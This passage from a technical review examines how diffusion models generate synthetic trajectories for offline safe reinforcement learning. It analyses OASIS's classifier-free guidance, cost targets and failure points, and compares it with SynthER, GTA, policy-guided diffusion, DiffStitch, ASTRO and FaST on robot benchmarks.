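*Guidance* means steering a diffusion model's samples toward a stated condition. OASIS uses *classifier-free guidance*, which runs the network twice at every denoising step, once with the target and once with the blank, and combines the two predictions:

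ε̂ = ε̂(∅) + w · [ε̂(target) − ε̂(∅)]

The weight w sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that for one of the 256 numbers in a stretch, the network predicts noise of 0.2 without a target and 0.5 with one. At w = 0 the sampler removes noise as if there were no target, using 0.2. At w = 1 it uses 0.5, the prediction for stretches with that cost and reward. At w = 2, the setting in OASIS, it uses

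0.2 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.8

which is beyond both predictions. The network estimated 0.2 and 0.5 from recorded stretches, but it never estimated 0.8, and there may be no recorded stretch in that direction.

The reason for going beyond 1 is that it makes the target count for more. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions shows, up to a scaling factor, the direction in which a noisy stretch becomes more likely to have the target labels. Weighting this difference by w corresponds, at any one noise level, to the density

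p(x) · p(target | x)ʷ

At w = 1, this is the ordinary distribution of stretches with the target labels. The probability of a stretch with a 90% chance of matching the target is multiplied by a factor three times as large as for one with a 30% chance. At w = 2, the factor is nine times as large, so doubtful matches become rare.

The finished samples don't follow this density exactly, because guidance breaks the link between the noisy distributions at successive steps. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for a simple case. Real examples with the target label cluster around −3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and a cruder model without the label produces a single cluster around 0. At w = 1, the sampler reproduces the two real clusters. At w = 2, the middle of the upper cluster is at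 about 5.5 according to their formula, and fewer than one in a hundred real examples in that cluster exceed this value. The samples also crowd toward the one the sampler would produce from zero starting noise, which reduces their variety.

Pfrommer and colleagues also saw both effects in large image models. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) mentions a familiar symptom, oversaturated colours. The equivalent in robot data might be a turn tighter than the robot can manage.

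Guidance also magnifies the network's errors. At w = 2, the formula gives twice the prediction with the target minus the prediction without it, so an error of 0.1 in the prediction with the target becomes 0.2. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues, who studied one-dimensional distributions with two components and concluded that even a small error in the score can send samples far outside the target distribution if the weight is large enough.

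How much this matters for safe learning is less clear. Chen and colleagues use classifier-free guidance in a planner, which generates a short stretch of trajectory, carries out the first few steps and then generates a new stretch. The guidance weight controls only cost, and the planner pushes toward reward by a separate method. On the driving simulator MetaDrive, with the strongest push toward reward, raising the weight from 1 to 8 cut the normalised cost from 1.84 to 0.21 and the reward from 0.51 to 0.31. With the weakest push, changing the weight hardly affected either score. (They write the formula differently, so their weight of 1 corresponds to 2 in OASIS.)

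So heavy guidance made the driving more cautious without any visible breakdown. But a planner discards most of each stretch it generates, including any implausible later part, whereas OASIS trains on all 31 transitions. Yao and colleagues tried different numbers of denoising steps but report results only for w = 2, so it is hard to tell how close that value is to the point where the data get worse.

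The main alternative, *classifier guidance*, trains a separate network to predict the cost of a noisy stretch of trajectory and follows its gradient toward lower cost. Chen and colleagues found that these predictions correlated weakly and inconsistently with the true total cost on several benchmark tasks. They also tested a version of their planner that steered cost with a classifier and reward with classifier-free guidance. It exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks compared, with normalised costs from 1.11 to 9.38, while the normal planner stayed within the limit on all five. This supports Yao and colleagues' decision not to use classifier guidance for cost. OASIS still needs its cost model, but only to label single steps after the noise has been removed, which is easier.

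### How old parts can make new behaviour

Yao and colleagues say their generator stitches suboptimal trajectories together. If it had only reckless and overcautious laps of Ball-Circle to work from, it would have to join the fast approach from a reckless lap to the gentle turn from an overcautious one.

A diffusion model can do this because much of what it learns is which states tend to follow which. If the approach and the turn pass through the same state, a path that follows the approach up to that state and the turn after it is plausible at every step. Ten recorded paths through a common state give 100 ways to pair an entry with an exit, only ten of which are in the recordings.

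The join works only if the whole state matches, including the velocity. Two paths often cross at the same position but at different speeds. Suppose a reckless ball reaches the line at 3 metres per second and a timid one at 1, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. Switching from the reckless path to the timid one within a step would take a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared. If the motors can manage only 5, the ball needs four steps to slow down and rolls another 0.8 metres, which takes it over the line.

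The diffusion model learns the laws of motion only from the recordings, and nothing in it enforces them. A well-trained model will seldom produce a jump as crude as this one, because no recorded stretch contains anything like it, but it may show the robot braking in two steps when it needs four. This is an *artefact*, a feature of the synthetic data that the real environment doesn't have, and it might not be visible in a plot of the path. Sometimes the model will get such a case right, for example by extending a pattern of braking from lower speeds. We can't tell which has happened from the recordings alone, because they contain no braking from that speed.

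The *GAS* paper argues that generative methods can't stitch together good transitions from suboptimal trajectories. This objection applies most directly to policies like the Constrained Decision Transformer, whose labels run to the end of the episode. OASIS labels short stretches, so, like GAS, it can find a good part of a bad trajectory.

OASIS may be able to do a lot without stitching. A reckless lap of 200 steps might alternate between 70 steps inside the lines and 30 outside. It contains 170 stretches of 31 consecutive steps, and 80 of them lie wholly inside the lines. Almost half the stretches therefore have zero cost, and they are fast. A generator that receives a low cost and a high reward as its target could imitate those.

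This would make the average transition in the dataset safer, but it would not teach the robot to brake. A stretch can end with the robot at top speed one step before the line and still have zero cost. That last state is *infeasible*, meaning that it breaks no constraint yet but no action can prevent a violation. The generator never produces a whole lap, so the cost critic has to connect one stretch to the next, and whether BCQ-Lag learns to avoid the infeasible state depends on other generated stretches that start near it.

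### An episode's limit and a target for 31 steps

The cost limit applies to an episode and the target applies to a stretch, so someone has to translate one into the other. The simplest translation gives each stretch its share of the total:

target = κ × 31 / (steps in the episode)

With κ = 20, this is about 3.1 in Ball-Circle, 2.1 in Car-Circle (300 steps), and 6.2 in Ball-Run (100 steps).

The rule in the OASIS paper is looser, requiring only that the target cost Ĉ be at most κ. If both numbers were counts of steps, a target of 20 would allow the ball to spend 20 of its 31 steps out of bounds. At that rate it would be outside for about 129 steps of a 200-step episode, more than six times the limit. Yao and colleagues plot examples with targets on a scale from 0 to 1, some of them strict, so the method doesn't have to be this loose. But how strict it is depends on the scale and on the three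 cost targets that the user picks, and κ does not determine these.

Equal shares are also a poor fit, because cost is uneven over a good lap. The best policy might use its whole allowance cutting across the lines at the two sides of the circle and incur no cost anywhere else, so the right target for a stretch depends on where the stretch starts. Asking for the same low cost everywhere is safer, but it leaves some of the allowance unused and probably gives up some reward.

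BCQ-Lag adds a second control because it trains with the limit for the full episode. If the synthetic data are safer than necessary, the multiplier λ falls and the policy can be optimized for more reward within those data. However, this correction relies on the cost critic, which is trained on the cost model's labels.

The start state can also make a target unreachable. OASIS draws its start states from the original recordings, and in a tempting dataset many of these are already out of bounds or moving fast towards the boundary. No real stretch from such a state has zero cost. If the target cost is zero, the model has to miss the target or produce a motion that the robot can't perform, and stronger guidance makes the impossible motion more likely. Yao and colleagues found that fixing the start state made little difference to the quality of the data. Leaving it free would remove the conflict,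 because the model could choose a start state that suits the target, but the dataset might then contain few examples of recovering from a dangerous position.

Reward targets raise a similar difficulty. As the reckless lap shows, short stretches with high reward and low cost are easier to find in a tempting dataset than whole trajectories of that kind, but these stretches occur mainly in the middle of the circle. Near the lines, a careful robot has to slow down and earns less reward, so a high reward target there conflicts with the low cost target.

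Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing what the label means. Their model learns what trajectories look like when their cost is *at most* ℓ, whereas OASIS learns what they look like when it *equals* a given value. A trajectory with a cost of 2 is then an example for every limit of 2 or more, so strict and loose limits share training data, and the user doesn't have to guess a cost that suits each starting point. They can also set separate limits for different parts of an episode. In one test they raised the limit from 1 to 3 and then to 10 while the robot was running, and the planner adjusted without retraining. A planner can use the cost so far to set the next limit, but someone generating a synthetic dataset has to choose its targets before any policy exists.

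### Requested and achieved values

Yao and colleagues tested whether the generator follows its targets by generating datasets for many combinations of target cost and target reward. They then compared each target with the dataset's average cost and reward, using a common scale from 0 to 1. The averages rose and fell with the targets. On their project page, they give two examples, one with low cost and medium reward and the other with medium cost and high reward, and describe the alignment as clear.

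They also mapped the car's positions in Car-Circle. With a target cost of 0.1 and a target reward of 0.5, the generated positions clustered between the two boundary lines. With both targets at 0.75, the positions moved out toward the circle, where laps earn more reward and cross the lines. In Drone-Circle, trajectories generated for a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.75 stayed out of the forbidden area.

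The comparison model was a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model that BCQ uses to propose actions, trained on the same data with the same targets. Changing the target barely changed the datasets it generated, and its trajectories were close copies of the recorded ones.

The way an autoencoder works probably explains this. It compresses a recorded stretch into a short code, then rebuilds the stretch from the code and the labels. A good code already describes the path, which largely determines the cost and the reward, so the rebuilding network can do well without using the labels. A diffusion model depends more on the labels, because at the start of sampling the stretch is almost pure noise and the labels are its main source of information about the path. The autoencoder's plotted trajectories were reconstructions of ten recorded ones. This is a hard test, since each code came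 from a path that the new target was supposed to change. The comparison shows that a generator can take a target as input without the target affecting its output. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders in general are unsuitable.

The test is limited as evidence about the synthetic data because an average can hit its target while individual stretches miss it. A dataset in which half the stretches have no cost and half have the maximum cost has the same average as one in which every stretch has half the maximum cost, but a policy would learn different things from the two datasets.

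A more serious limit is that the achieved values come from the learned reward and cost models. No robot drove the generated paths, even in simulation. If the cost model underestimates the cost of some kind of motion, the dataset will appear to meet its target when it doesn't. The position maps provide a partial check that doesn't rely on the cost model, because cost in Car-Circle depends only on the car's position and the maps show which points lie outside the lines. They show that the generator placed the car where it should be, but not that a real car could have got there by the recorded actions.

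### Where each learned part can fail

| Part | What it supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 32 states | It joins states that no action can connect, or it misses the target and repeats common recordings |
| Inverse dynamics model | the action between two states | It returns an action even when none would work, and where several would work it may return an average that doesn't |
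| Reward model | the reward of each step | It extrapolates when a generated step is better than any in the recordings |
| Cost model | the cost of each step | It blurs the sharp change from 0 to 1 at a boundary, and it has few violations to learn from if the recordings are timid |
| BCQ-Lag's critics | long-run reward and cost | They inherit the errors above and add their own when they connect one stretch to the next |

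If the cost model underestimates cost by an average of 0.05 per step, the total for a 200-step episode is 10 too low, which is half the cost limit in these experiments. This risk is avoidable in Circle tasks, because the exact cost can be computed from the position. A learned cost model is necessary only where nobody can write down the cost rule, and its errors are also harder to notice there. The OASIS theorems account for errors in the diffusion and inverse dynamics models, but not for wrong reward or cost labels.

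Correct labels don't guarantee a correct transition either. In the impossible join, the ball slows from 3 metres per second to 1 in a single step and stays inside the line. The inverse dynamics model's training data contains no such change, so the model would plausibly label the action as full braking. The cost model returns 0, which is correct for the ball's position. The finished transition makes it look as though full braking at the line, at top speed, is enough to avoid a violation, but a real ball would still be moving at 2.5 metres per second and would roll across.

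## Other ways to steer a generator toward better behaviour

OASIS generates short sequences of states and steers them with a target cost and a target reward. Other generators may produce single transitions or trajectories, and may steer them with a higher return, the policy in training, a pair of recordings to connect, or a critic. The methods below aim to raise reward and none accounts for cost, so each would need changes before it could be used for safe learning.

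Most of the tests use D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline learning without costs. Its main robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a running robot called halfcheetah. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data from the whole course of that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data from a mediocre policy and an expert. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert. Two learning algorithms appear repeatedly in the tests. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard critic-based method, and IQL trains its critics without estimating the value of any unrecorded action.

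### SynthER: more of the same data

SynthER is the simplest of these generators and has no steering. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) represents each transition as a list of numbers containing the state, action, reward, next state and a flag for the end of the episode (42 numbers for the walker). It trains a diffusion model on these lists, generates five million transitions, and trains the policy on those alone.

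Replacing the recordings with synthetic data made little difference on the standard locomotion datasets, most of which have at least a million transitions. The average score went from 59.0 to 60.0 with TD3+BC and from 62.1 to 63.7 with IQL. Data from older generators could not replace the recordings without loss. On one halfcheetah dataset, TD3+BC scored 45.9 with data from the diffusion model, 27.1 with data from a variational autoencoder and 24.3 with data from a generative adversarial network.

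The gains were much larger when recordings were scarce. Lu and colleagues cut the walker datasets down to between about 20,000 and 200,000 transitions and used SynthER to expand them to five million. Policies trained on data expanded from 3% of the medium-expert set, about 60,000 transitions, scored nearly as well as those trained with the whole set. Adding small random noise to the recorded states, a common way to enlarge a dataset, worked much less well. SynthER's transitions were generally further from the recordings than the noisy copies were, yet they matched the robot's motion in the simulator more closely.

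However, "Synthetic Experience Replay" made its small datasets by picking transitions at random from the large ones. A random 3% still includes transitions from nearly every situation in the full data. In practice, a small dataset usually consists of a few whole episodes, which may leave out entire situations, so the result probably overstates what SynthER could do with a short log from a real machine.

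Generating more data helps only up to a point. On the walker's medium-replay data, Lu and colleagues tried ten amounts between 50,000 and five million, and performance levelled off toward the top of the range. This makes sense because every sample comes from a model of the same recordings, so more samples show more of what the model has learned but add no information about the robot. Extra synthetic data did let TD3+BC benefit from a larger neural network, which raised its average score to 65.9, whereas the larger network gained almost nothing from the original data. IQL didn't benefit from a larger network.

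To use SynthER for safe learning, one could add the cost as one more number in each transition. The policy would then have cost labels to learn from, but if the original dataset were tempting, the five million generated transitions would be too. The cost could also be hard to model, because in many of these tasks it is either 0 or 1, like the flag for the end of an episode, and diffusion models are designed for continuous numbers. Lu and colleagues found the flag hard to model where it was rare, and settled for rounding the model's output at 0.5. If violations are rare in the data, the same rounding could erase many of them.

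### GTA: reworking a recording for a higher return

GTA, short for "generative trajectory augmentation", starts from a real trajectory and tries to improve it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, train a diffusion model on stretches of states, actions and rewards, usually 32 or 128 steps long. Each stretch has a label, the discounted reward from its first step to the end of the episode. To make new data, the program

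1. picks a recorded stretch, favouring those with high returns in most of the locomotion tests;
2. adds noise for only a fraction μ of the usual steps;
3. multiplies the stretch's return by a factor α, between 1.1 and 1.5 in most tests;
4. removes the noise with classifier-free guidance toward that higher return.

With μ = 0.5 and 128 denoising steps, for example, the program adds the noise of step 64 and removes noise from there. If the original return was 50 and α is 1.3, the target is 65. A small μ preserves most of the original path, while μ = 1 erases nearly all of it, which is effectively generating a stretch from scratch. The guidance is strong, equivalent to a weight of 3 rather than 2 in the OASIS formula.

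On the medium halfcheetah data, Lee and colleagues compared raising each return by a proportion with asking for the same high return every time. Proportional targets gave a wider range of rewards and a higher average, while the fixed target produced stretches that clustered near the best return in the data. Lee and colleagues measured these rewards by putting the generated states and actions into the simulator. This is stronger evidence than Yao and colleagues had for OASIS, where the achieved rewards and costs came from learned models.

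Across nine locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 76.9 when trained on the recordings, 78.6 with SynthER and 84.6 with GTA. IQL averaged 78.5, 82.0 and 86.1. But Lee and colleagues tuned μ, α and other settings for each dataset. With μ = 0.25 and α = 1.1 on every dataset, GTA's average with TD3+BC was 79.9, only slightly better than SynthER's. The best amount of noise depends on the quality of the data. More noise helped on halfcheetah's medium data, but μ = 0.25 worked best on its medium-expert data, presumably because larger values spoiled trajectories that were already good.

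GTA also directly compares single transitions with trajectories. When Lee and colleagues cut the stretches to one step, the error in the generated motion was at least five times as large as with longer stretches. The policy scored 21% higher with longer stretches than with single steps. Beyond 16 steps, the length made little difference.

This difference seems to be larger in tasks that give reward only at the goal, such as AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. On six AntMaze datasets, IQL averaged 56.5 on the recordings, 33.0 with SynthER and 62.8 with GTA. (The paper gives 62.75 as GTA's average over nine maze tasks, but that is its average on these six. Over all nine it is 59.2.) In later tests by another group, with the same algorithm on AntMaze, SynthER raised the score from 57.3 to 63.5. Lee and colleagues trained on SynthER's data alone, while the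 later tests seem to have kept the recordings as well, which may explain the different results. If so, single transitions are a poor replacement for recordings of a long task but can still be a useful supplement.

The obvious way to include cost is to give each stretch a second label, as OASIS does. The cost target would have to come from the limit, because a multiplier can leave the cost too high. Cutting every cost by 30%, for example, would only bring a lap with a cost of 60 down to 42, far above a limit of 20.

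Partial noising has another difficulty. A small μ changes only the details of a path, but a reckless lap of Ball-Circle crosses the lines because of its broad shape. Making the lap safe would therefore take a large μ, which loses much of the benefit of starting from a real trajectory.

Lee and colleagues already subtract 100 from the reward on any step that ends an episode early, such as a fall, so a higher target return steers the generator away from falling. One could subtract a penalty for each unit of cost in the same way, but a fixed penalty doesn't enforce a limit on cost, because the generator could reach a higher return by generating faster movement and accepting the penalty.

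GTA has no separate model to check the motion it generates, and Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not help much in tasks where small violations of physics have serious consequences. Other generators steered by return split the task between several models. For example, *MASTARS* (2026), a method for teams of agents, generates only the agents' observations and uses separate models to fill in the actions and rewards.

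### Policy-guided diffusion: following the learner

As a policy improves, it drifts away from the recordings, so they cover fewer and fewer of the situations it would now get into. A learner with access to the environment can collect new data with its current policy. In *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) try to generate that data instead.

The probability that a policy π produces a particular trajectory is

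p_π(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, T is the probability of the next state, and Π multiplies over all the steps. The formula for the behaviour policy π_β is the same with π_β in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the starting state and the physics, which don't depend on the policy, and leaves

p_π(τ) = p_β(τ) · Πₜ [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ)]

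Thus the trajectories of the new policy are the recorded ones with different weights, and nobody needs to model T separately. To sample from this distribution, a diffusion model needs its score:

∇log p_π(τ) = ∇log p_β(τ) + Σₜ [∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) − ∇log π_β(aₜ | sₜ)]

A diffusion model trained on the recordings estimates the first term. The second is easy to compute, because the program has the policy it is training. The third requires the behaviour policy, which is usually unknown, and Jackson and colleagues leave it out. They also add a weight λ to the second term. The distribution they aim for is then

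p_β(τ) · [Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)]^λ

Suppose the only decision is whether to brake or accelerate as the ball nears the boundary line. The recorded policy brakes 10% of the time, and the new policy brakes 90% of the time. At λ = 0 the generator reproduces the recordings, so 10% of its samples brake. At λ = 1 the weights for braking and accelerating are 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, which are equal, so half the samples brake. At λ = 2 the weights are 0.1 × 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.01, so 90% of the samples brake, which happens to match the new policy. If the recordings contain no braking there, the first factor is zero and no value of λ can produce braking.

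Jackson and colleagues regard leaving the term out as useful regularisation, because it keeps the samples close to the recordings, where the diffusion model is more accurate. But the formula is approximate, because it adds the policy's gradient to noisy trajectories and the derivation holds only as the noise approaches zero. In practice, they apply the gradient only to the actions and let the diffusion model adjust the states to match.

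The method generates about 16,000 trajectories of 16 steps, trains the policy on them for 250,000 updates, generates a new set with the updated policy, and continues for four rounds. With TD3+BC, the average score on nine locomotion datasets was 44.5 after training on the recordings, 41.1 after training on unguided synthetic data and 49.5 after training on guided synthetic data. With IQL, the gain was small, from 46.9 to 47.9.

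About three quarters of the TD3+BC gain came from a single dataset, the hopper's medium-replay data, where the score rose from 58.6 to 91.9. TD3+BC's scores on that dataset vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 in Lu and colleagues' tests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from steadier training rather than better behaviour in the data.

The evidence on accuracy is more convincing. Jackson and colleagues compared their trajectories with those of PETS, a dynamics model that predicts one step at a time, by replaying the same actions in the simulator. They set λ so that both sets of trajectories fitted the policy about equally well. Over 16 steps, policy-guided diffusion made clearly smaller errors. Its errors were also similar for weak, mediocre and expert policies, whereas PETS did much worse with the weak and expert policies, whose behaviour differed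 from its training data.

For safe learning, the trajectories would need cost labels, and the policy in training would need a cost limit. The guidance would then favour safe behaviour only to the extent that the policy was safe. If the cost critic underestimates the danger of a fast approach, the policy will choose it and the generator will produce more of it. Training on these extra samples could help correct the critic's estimate, but only if the generated consequences and cost labels are right, and a diffusion model trained on recordings without fast approaches has little basis for either. On a tempting dataset, the factor p_β(τ) also shifts the samples back toward reckless driving. In the example, the new policy brakes nine times out of ten, yet at λ = 1 half its training data shows the ball accelerating toward the line.

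### DiffStitch: building a bridge between two recordings

OASIS and GTA leave it to chance whether a generated stretch connects two recordings. DiffStitch connects them on purpose. Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffStitch*, take a low-reward trajectory and a high-reward one and build a bridge from the end of the first to the start of the second:

1. A diffusion model continues the low-reward trajectory from its last state. The program finds the generated state most similar to the first state of the high-reward trajectory, and counts the steps it took to get there.
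2. The diffusion model fills in that number of states between the two trajectories.
3. An inverse dynamics model supplies the actions and a reward model supplies the rewards.
4. A dynamics model predicts the next state from each state and action. If any prediction is too far from the generated state, the program discards the bridge.

Counting the steps matters because a bridge of the wrong length can't be physically correct. A ball that needs four steps to brake can't do it in two. But the count depends on cosine similarity, a rough measure that compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. If a state consisted only of position and velocity, a ball twice as far from the centre and moving twice as fast would count as a perfect match.

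In a tempting dataset, the high-reward trajectories are the reckless ones, so training on DiffStitch's data would teach careful robots to become reckless. A safe version would have to choose pairs by cost as well as reward, for instance by joining a fast start to a careful finish. It would also need a cost model for the bridge and a check that the total cost of the start, bridge and finish stays within κ.

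### ASTRO: correcting the gap between intended and reached states

ASTRO also builds bridges, but it changes how the program chooses their endpoints and how it produces the actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, point out that two states can look similar although the robot can't get from one to the other in the time available, for example because a wall separates them. They train a network ψ that turns each state into a list of numbers such that

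‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ ≈ the fewest steps needed to get from s to g

Two points on opposite sides of a wall are then far apart if the path around it is long. For a bridge of M steps, the program picks the recorded state whose distance from the end of the first trajectory is closest to M.

ASTRO's planner is a diffusion model that generates actions rather than states. A second diffusion model, trained on the recordings, predicts which states those actions would lead to. The difference between the intended and the predicted states is

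δ = ‖intended states − predicted states‖²

At each denoising step, the planner receives the current δ and adjusts the actions. For instance, if the planned braking would leave the ball half a metre past its target, δ is large and the next version of the plan can brake earlier. Training adds an extra penalty whenever the planner's actions miss the intended states by more than the recorded actions would. The finished trajectory contains the predicted states, not the intended ones, so its states and actions are consistent with each other to the extent that the dynamics model is accurate.

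Yu and colleagues tested the method on AntMaze and OGBench, a harder set of tasks in which many recordings are short fragments. They used IQL and a newer algorithm, FQL, which has a more flexible policy. The scores are averages over three groups of tasks.

| Training data | IQL | FQL |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 36.1 | 55.5 |
| With SynthER | 37.9 | 56.0 |
| With DiffStitch | 39.0 | 58.9 |
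| With ASTRO | 45.5 | 65.7 |

The gains were uneven. On a large OGBench maze, ASTRO raised FQL's score from 29.2 to 57.3, but in the largest maze IQL scored zero with every kind of data.

Yu and colleagues replaced parts of ASTRO to see which ones mattered. On four locomotion tasks, FQL averaged 18.6 when trained on the recordings alone and 36.8 with ASTRO's synthetic data. Choosing endpoints by ordinary distance reduced the ASTRO score to 25.9, about the same as choosing them at random. Generating states and filling in the actions with an inverse dynamics model, as DiffStitch and OASIS do, reduced it to 22.2. For a humanoid robot, that version scored 11.5, worse than FQL's 17.5 without synthetic data. In the large maze, the rate of violations of the robot's dynamics was 17.4% with the inverse dynamics model and 5.3% with ASTRO.

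These results are a warning for OASIS, although a humanoid is much harder to control than a rolling ball. An inverse dynamics model will often be good enough for Ball-Circle, where the state has few variables and actions affect motion in a simple way. It is riskier for a machine with many joints, where a small error in the planned states can lead to very different motor commands.

ASTRO's measure of distance would need to change for safe learning. The path with the fewest steps between two points may cross a forbidden area, so the program could choose endpoints that the robot can't connect both quickly and safely. One could train ψ on a version of the task in which forbidden states count as walls, or add a penalty for each unit of cost. The deviation δ has a similar limitation because it treats all errors of the same size alike. A ten-centimetre miss is harmless in the middle of the circle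 but can turn a safe step into a violation at the boundary.

### FaST: one model for each part of a transition

FaST, or "factored synthesis of transitions", goes back to single transitions. Campa, Das and Das (2026), in *FaST*, published in November 2026, replace the single diffusion model with five smaller models, one for each part of the transition. The chain rule of probability allows this without any assumption about the robot:

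P(s, a, s′, r, d) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(r | s, a, s′) · P(d | s, a, s′, r)

Here d is 1 if the episode ends on that step and 0 otherwise. The program draws a state, then an action for that state, then the next state, and so on. Each model suits its own part of the job:

- **State.** A network generates the state one number at a time, each depending on the numbers before it. Every number stays within its recorded range.
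- **Action.** A network outputs a mixture of 15 bell curves. A falling hopper may be able to recover in several ways, and a mixture can represent them all, whereas an average of them might not work. A transformation keeps the actions within the motors' limits.
- **Next state.** Seven networks predict the change from the current state, and the program averages their predictions.
- **Reward.** One small network predicts it from the state, action and next state.
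- **Termination.** Fifty randomised decision trees predict whether the episode ends. The simulator stops an episode when, for example, the hopper's height or angle leaves a fixed range, and decision trees are good at learning such thresholds.

This unsteered form of FaST does about as well as SynthER. Its scores were 1.7 points higher on average over the 18 combinations of locomotion dataset and learning algorithm. The differences ranged from 101.5 against SynthER's 85.7 on one hopper dataset to 52.9 against 62.1 on another. FaST generated a million transitions in 19 seconds on one graphics card, more than 90 times as fast as SynthER, which took 29 minutes. Training FaST took a little over two hours, about three times as long as training SynthER.

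### Choosing the best of ten actions

Having a separate action model also allows a simple kind of steering. For each generated state, the program draws ten actions and scores each by its estimated *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − V(s)

Q₁ and Q₂ are two critics' estimates of the return after action a, and V is the baseline value of the state. IQL estimates all three from the recordings. The program keeps the action with the highest advantage, and the other models produce the next state, reward and termination for it. This leaves the distribution of starting states unchanged, whereas guidance toward a high return changes the states as well as the actions. Campa and colleagues make this point about GODA, a 2025 method that generates single transitions for returns 10% above high recorded ones.

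They tested the method in 12 settings, using TD3+BC and IQL on the medium and medium-replay data of three robots. Training on the selected transitions beat training on the real recordings in 11 settings, and the average gain over all 12 was 8.9 points. The exception was IQL on the walker's medium data, where the selected transitions scored 77.7 and the recordings 78.6. The largest gain, 28.4 points, was again for TD3+BC on the hopper's medium-replay data, where training on recordings is erratic. The gains for halfcheetah are smaller but more reliable. On its medium data, the recordings and both unsteered generators scored about 48, and selection raised this to about 53 with very little variation.

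Most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. On the walker's medium-replay data with TD3+BC, the score was 79.1 with one candidate, 90.0 with five, 90.7 with ten and 91.2 with twenty.

The alternative is to generate five times as many transitions as needed and keep the fifth with the highest advantage. This gained only 4.2 points on average over the same 12 settings, probably because it discards states along with poor actions. But it works with any generator. Applied to SynthER on medium-replay data, it scored 99.7 and 101.8 on the hopper with the two learning algorithms, better than FaST's 90.8 and 93.8. FaST did better on halfcheetah and about as well or slightly better on the walker. So the argument for selecting actions is partly about speed, since generating five times the needed transitions takes SynthER about 2.4 hours and FaST about a minute and a half.

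### When the advantage estimate fails

On medium-expert data, choosing the best action sometimes did great damage.

| Medium-expert data | Real recordings | FaST, no selection | Best fifth of transitions | Best of ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, TD3+BC | 88.6 | 82.0 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Halfcheetah, IQL | 93.1 | 92.9 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 99.1 | 102.4 | 109.1 | 102.2 |
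| Hopper, IQL | 79.9 | 101.5 | 48.9 | 44.2 |
| Walker, TD3+BC | 110.4 | 110.0 | 111.8 | 112.6 |
| Walker, IQL | 111.6 | 111.4 | 112.6 | 113.9 |

Campa and colleagues trace the failures to the advantage estimate. Filtering transitions and redrawing actions are quite different operations, but both rely on this estimate, and wherever one failed, the other failed to about the same degree. The generator is not the main problem, because FaST without selection did well on the same data. Another possible explanation is that both operations favour less common actions, for which the model of the next state may be less accurate.

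Campa and colleagues suggest that the mixture of two policies makes the baseline V inaccurate. In states that both the expert and the mediocre policy visit, the estimate may then rank the mediocre policy's actions higher. This can't be the direct cause when the program chooses among ten actions, because V(s) is the same for all ten and doesn't affect their order. An inaccurate baseline could still do harm indirectly, since IQL trains Q₁ and Q₂ on the value of the next state. The suggestion is untested, and it doesn't explain why selection helped the walker on the same kind of mixture. Campa and colleagues recommend selection only for medium and medium-replay data.

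This failure is a concern for safe learning because its recordings often come from a mixture of reckless and timid policies. An engineer who can't test the policy couldn't easily tell in advance whether a dataset would behave like the walker's or the hopper's.

In other respects, FaST would be the easiest of these methods to extend to cost. A sixth model could predict the cost of each transition. Decision trees would suit this task because the two boundary lines in Ball-Circle are thresholds on one coordinate, like the limits on the hopper's height. To choose among the ten actions, the program could subtract λ times the estimated cost from the estimated reward, as BCQ-Lag does, or rule out actions whose estimated cost is too high, as the Q-learning Penalized Transformer does. Errors in the estimated cost would affect either rule.

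The states would still be a problem, because FaST reproduces the recorded distribution of states, and a tempting dataset would give many dangerous ones. Better actions in those states would show how to recover, but there would still be few examples of careful driving. The ten candidate actions also come from a model of recorded actions, so if nobody braked hard near the line, probably none of the candidates will be hard braking. FaST also generates each transition independently, so it can't build a path from one region to another, which is why Campa and colleagues did not test it on tasks like AntMaze.

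The table compares the six methods with OASIS.

| Method | Unit | Steering signal | Source of actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | Stretch of 32 states | Target cost and reward | Inverse dynamics model | Targets may be unreachable, and nothing checks the motion |
| SynthER | Single transition | None | Diffusion model, together with the states | It reproduces bad behaviour as often as it was recorded |
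| GTA | Stretch of states, actions and rewards | A return somewhat above the original | Diffusion model, together with the states | A lightly changed reckless path stays reckless |
| Policy-guided diffusion | Trajectory of 16 steps | The policy in training | Diffusion model, adjusted toward the policy | It follows the policy's mistakes |
| DiffStitch | Bridge between two trajectories | A high-reward trajectory to reach | Inverse dynamics model | It leads toward reckless runs if those earn the most |
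| ASTRO | Bridge between two trajectories | A reachable state, and the gap between intended and predicted states | Diffusion planner | It depends on a learned dynamics model, and the quickest route may be unsafe |
| FaST | Single transition | Estimated advantage of ten actions | Separate action model | A wrong advantage estimate makes the data worse |

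## Simulating violations that the recordings lack

Carefully collected data can lack violations, which is the opposite problem to that of a tempting dataset. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle, the recordings contain no collisions and every cost label is 0. The cost critic's target is then 0 + γ × 0 at every step, so it estimates 0 everywhere, and the policy can maximise reward as though there were no cost limit.

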